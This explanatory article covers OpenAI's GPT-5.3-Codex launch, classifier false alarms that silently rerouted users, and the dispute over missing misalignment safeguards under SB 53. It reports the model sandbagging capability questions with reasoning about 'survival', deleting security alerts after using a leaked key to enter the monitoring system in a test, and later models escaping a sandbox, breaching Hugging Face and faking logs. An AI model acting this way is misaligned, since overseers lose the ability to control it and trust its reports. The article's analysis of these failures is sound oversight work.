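Within a week of the launch, some developers who had selected GPT-5.3-Codex found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the technology forum Hacker News, a Pro subscriber reported that the service suddenly became slower and felt different on the afternoon of 12 February. The user turned on the program's logs, which listed GPT-5.2 as the model behind the response. The problem later returned, even though the user had passed OpenAI's identity check by then.

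OpenAI's documentation supports the complaint that the switch was silent. When OpenAI wrote *Cyber Safety*, only the newest test version of its command-line tool notified users of rerouting. The company promised to add the same notice to its other programs within days. Until then, many users could detect rerouting mainly from logs or a change in quality.

The cause is less certain. In a Hacker News discussion started by usefulposter, one commenter gave a second-hand account that a bug had led OpenAI to flag some users wrongly for cyber abuse and that OpenAI appeared to have fixed it. OpenAI's documentation mentions no bug and describes occasional mistakes as expected while the company adjusted its classifiers. Both explanations could be true, since a bug could have made an already cautious system flag many more people than OpenAI intended.

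OpenAI did not say in that documentation how many users were affected, only that it expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic". Its remedies were the notices, a command for reporting mistakes, restored access through TAC, and a planned move to checks on individual requests. Another commenter in the same discussion objected that they had not agreed to pay for a worse model, which these remedies did not address. On OpenAI's community forum, a user complained that "false triggers" were locking people out of a model they had already been using.

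OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without knowing whether it could do what the threshold describes. Developers who lost access to the model were inconvenienced whether or not it could. Rerouting them silently made this worse than necessary, because users could not report mistakes they didn't know about.

### From a coding tool to ChatGPT

On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and carried the safeguards over to it in ChatGPT and the API. As with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI reported that the Safety Advisory Group had found the safeguards sufficient. The new model passed 11 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios, one fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex, but solved five of the 11 challenges in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, where GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none.

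OpenAI also divided trusted access (TAC) into more levels. TAC began with automated identity checks, and in April OpenAI added tiers for people willing to do more to prove that they worked in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. On 14 April OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses legitimate security work less often. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) notes that OpenAI limited the model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. By August, approved defenders could apply for two tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

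False alarms persisted into late August, when the blogger Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, called them "a live issue" and listed six user reports from Codex's public issue tracker. The triggers he named included everyday programming terms such as "secrets", "token" and "sync". His list cannot show how common the problem was, but it does show that the adjustments since February had not removed it.

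OpenAI may temporarily revoke API access if suspicious activity passes a set threshold, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*, which it wrote after adding a model classified as Critical. If a company has not labelled its end users, one person's requests can cause all of them to lose access. Companies can appeal to have access restored before a seven-day period ends. OpenAI warns that it may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

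## How critics and the press responded, and the dispute over a missing safeguard

The first press reports focused on the risk and the restrictions. On launch day, Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.3-Codex "with unusually tight controls" and holding back full developer access. She interpreted Altman's statement that the model "hits 'high'" to mean that OpenAI believed it could meaningfully enable real-world cyber harm, which goes further than the system card. She also reported that OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence", but she relied on the narrower disclaimer in the launch post.

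Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer, praised the decision. If a company doesn't know that a model is below High, he argued, it should treat the model as High. He was less impressed by the card as a whole. It ran to 33 pages, compared with 212 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released the same day, although he accepted that a specialised coding model needed less coverage. His most serious criticism was that OpenAI had not put in place a safeguard that he believed its own rules required.

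### The allegation under SB 53

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, publicly made the same criticism within days of the launch. It alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards that its Preparedness Framework requires at High capability in cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). These safeguards protect against harm that a model causes on its own initiative. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore broken SB 53, a California law in force since January.

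Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) advised developers covered by the law to prepare a "frontier AI framework" for managing risks, along with procedures for reporting critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers must follow the framework they publish and may not make misleading statements about their compliance. The law covers catastrophic risks, which Nolan described as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

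SB 53 lets a company decide most of what goes into its safety plan and change the plan when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

The statute caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. It also exempts a company's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption could protect OpenAI's claim to have complied, but it does not cover a failure to follow the framework. The legal case depends on the Preparedness Framework being the document that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow. OpenAI has published a separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers loss of control, including a model evading its developer's controls.

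Mowshowitz thought the fines under SB 53 were too small to matter and wrote that he would not delay the release by even a day to avoid them. In his view, the law mainly helped by making the failure easy to explain, because people understand an accusation that a company broke the law. But he also pointed out that the law punished OpenAI for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them, and that a company with vaguer promises would have had less to fear.

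SB 53 does not provide for an independent check either. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes it as the state's second attempt to regulate the largest AI companies comprehensively. The first bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits of their safety practices, but Newsom vetoed it, according to Mission Local. Without such audits, the public depends largely on what OpenAI chooses to disclose, and the Midas Project based its case on OpenAI's own documents.

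### The text of the framework

The disputed requirement concerns OpenAI's use of the model inside the company, although the public launch prompted the complaint. The two sides disagree about whether it applies to every model at High capability in cybersecurity or only to one that also has long-range autonomy. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Three passages in the framework bear on the question:

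| Passage | What OpenAI wrote | Is long-range autonomy a condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, risk column | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage all other risks | Yes |
| Cybersecurity, safeguards column | Require misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment | No |
| Research categories, long-range autonomy | Require a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category | Unclear |

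The critics rely on the safeguards column. OpenAI limited the requirement there to "large-scale internal deployment", so it evidently could have added a condition about autonomy, but it did not. OpenAI did not define "large-scale", but its defence did not depend on the amount of internal use.

OpenAI's reading relies on the link between the table's risk and safeguard columns. The safeguard column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and the only risk in that row involving a misaligned model depends on long-range autonomy, so it makes sense that the safeguard should apply only when a model has that autonomy.

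The third passage is harder to interpret. Read alone, it would require a misalignment report for any model at High, even one that is High only in biology. But OpenAI's biology row lists no misalignment safeguards, so the passage more likely covers models that have long-range autonomy and are also High in some category. This interpretation is a problem for OpenAI, because if that combination already calls for a misalignment report in every category, the separate requirement under cybersecurity adds little unless it also applies to models without long-range autonomy. The separate requirement may still add something, since OpenAI listed the report only as a "potential response".

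The ambiguity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework predates February 2026. In April 2025, when version 2 came out, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* stated that High capability in cybersecurity would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. Its author, who was highly critical of OpenAI and had no reason to make excuses for it, called the result of working through the text "confusing" in a footnote on what triggers these safeguards. Elsewhere the author suggested that long-range autonomy might be the crucial capability and that the framework was unclear on this.

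The critics' reading is still more natural, because a reader checking what OpenAI must do at High would look in the safeguards column, which doesn't include the condition. But the text is less clear than some critics claimed.

### OpenAI's reply and the critics' response

OpenAI had addressed this charge in a note in the system card before anyone made it. The company wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every internal deployment at High capability in cybersecurity needs these safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

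After the Midas Project's complaint, an OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53. The spokesperson said that the model had gone through the full testing and governance process and "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), had confirmed this judgment.

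Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, accused OpenAI of calling its criteria ambiguous instead of updating its plan before the release or admitting that it had not followed the plan. After reading the documents, he wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Mowshowitz agreed and concluded that OpenAI had violated its framework. He wrote that he had seen no credible argument that it had complied with SB 53.

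The Midas Project added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. This is a good objection under either reading. The note in the card shows that OpenAI knew about the problem by launch day. It could have published an amended framework first, but instead explained the change of wording in the same document that announced the model.

### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

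Under its own reading, OpenAI would be in the right only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for this ability. It relied on proxies and named only one, Terminal-Bench, a test of tasks on a computer's command line.

Mowshowitz therefore argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy either, so by the principle he had praised, it should have taken the same precaution. Noam Brown of OpenAI criticised Anthropic for the ad hoc way it had decided to release Claude Opus 4.6. Calvin considered the criticism valid but asked why it did not apply at least equally to OpenAI's judgment about autonomy.

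OpenAI can point out that it had set canary thresholds for cybersecurity, all of which the model had passed, but had none for autonomy. A precaution for autonomy might therefore have to cover every capable model until OpenAI developed a better test. But OpenAI was responsible for the lack of a test. The first version of the framework had tracked "Model Autonomy" as a category. In version 2, OpenAI moved long-range autonomy to its research categories and committed to working towards rigorous evaluations. Ten months later, it still had no robust test. Mowshowitz had objected at the time of the change, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that autonomy was emerging rapidly and that OpenAI should keep tracking it at the top level.

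The critics' reading would not have made the requirement impossible to meet. In an appendix to the framework, OpenAI lists five claims it can use to show that it has dealt with the risk of a misaligned model, and one or more may be enough:

- the model lacks the ability to act autonomously
- its values are aligned with human values
- it reliably follows instructions
- human and AI oversight can detect and prevent harm
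- the surrounding system gives it no means of causing harm.

Both readings therefore depend on the model's autonomy, but they differ on what OpenAI had to show. The critics read the text as requiring OpenAI to show that the model could not act autonomously, and the appendix names long-range autonomy evaluations as the evidence. As OpenAI applied its own reading, it was enough that the model had not demonstrated this ability in proxy tests. The lack of a robust evaluation is much more damaging to OpenAI if the critics are right about the text.

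OpenAI could not use the claim about oversight as a substitute. It had been monitoring its internally deployed models for five months, and the system covered all internal Codex use with standard software. But the monitoring was asynchronous, so it examined actions after the model had taken them and could not stop them. OpenAI admitted that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, though it thought the monitoring suggested a low propensity for misalignment.

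Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex averaged a best-of-ten score of 0.88 out of 1 on Apollo's sabotage tasks, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. The model seldom acted deceptively, but it sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its capabilities, and in some cases its reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

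These results make it harder to accept OpenAI's statement that it had no evidence of a propensity for relevant misalignment. Apollo also warned that the gains in sabotage could weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability to do harm, and OpenAI's argument about autonomy was one of these. However, Apollo had explicitly told the model to commit sabotage, and the tasks were short and did not test whether it could hide its work from realistic monitoring.

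Other evidence suggested that the model could work independently for long periods. OpenAI wrote of "improved long-horizon autonomy" when discussing its simulated network attacks, and CAISI, the US government testing body, had seen the model make progress over tens of hours. The model scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the one proxy OpenAI named, up from 64% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Shumer (2026), an early tester, declared in *My GPT-5.3-Codex Review* that "Full Autonomy Has Arrived" and reported that the model did not get confused during runs lasting hours. OpenAI also promoted such use to developers in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*. The Midas Project argued that even the previous, less advanced model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

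One incident in OpenAI's tests resembled the risk described in the framework. In a scenario about evading detection, OpenAI found that the model set off security alerts that blocked it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. The model had been assigned the attack, so the incident is evidence of ability, not of a tendency to misbehave. But disabling monitoring is one of the abilities that make a misaligned model dangerous.

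However, OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy requires a model to be able to carry out something as difficult as a whole cyberattack without direction, including deceiving people where necessary. Hours of programming towards a clear goal do not show that a model can do this. GPT-5.3-Codex had also solved none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, and it later failed to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack.

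OpenAI was therefore probably right that the model could not reliably do what its definition describes. Irregular's result, which OpenAI had before the launch, supported that conclusion better than Terminal-Bench did. But Irregular's runs were limited in length, and failure in such runs is weaker evidence than the appendix seems to require.

### What happened after February

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI transparency and safety, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have become public since.

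The dispute returned after a much more serious incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test environment, used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased system. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board, 700 joined the attack and some faked parts of their activity logs.

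This was close to the scenario in the framework's risk column, in which an autonomous model bypasses sandboxing or monitoring. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that Johnston had renewed his charge. Johnston argued that OpenAI had excused itself in February by saying its model lacked long-range autonomy. He thought the model behind the breach plainly had that autonomy, and he asked "where are the safeguards now".

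Later models carried out the breach, so it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. But OpenAI could not easily use its February defence for those models. It was treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, and by its own reading, it needed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use if the model also had long-range autonomy.

Johnston and Calvin also thought that the models had reached the Critical threshold. Johnston conceded that this was disputable, because OpenAI's definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the flaws used in the attack might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about Critical but promised a technical report. An outside investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research could not settle whether the safeguards had been adequate. Mission Local reported that the researchers had agreed,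 at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effective the relevant safeguards were.

The rule itself also had a gap. The models escaped during an evaluation, which OpenAI could argue was not a "large-scale internal deployment". If evaluations do not count, neither reading of the disputed sentence would have required misalignment safeguards for that evaluation.

SB 53 had a similar gap. At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law. Mission Local explains that the reporting duty covers a limited set of incidents outside evaluations. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation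 into the breach, but not into the February launch.

OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. The company had once opposed the law and was the first major AI developer to call for changes to it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls.

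Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI had begun rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's 1 September announcement that Astra met the Critical threshold still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI does not appear to have published the clarification it promised in February.

OpenAI's practice has changed more than its published rules. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) states that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools, whether or not it has found that a model has long-range autonomy.
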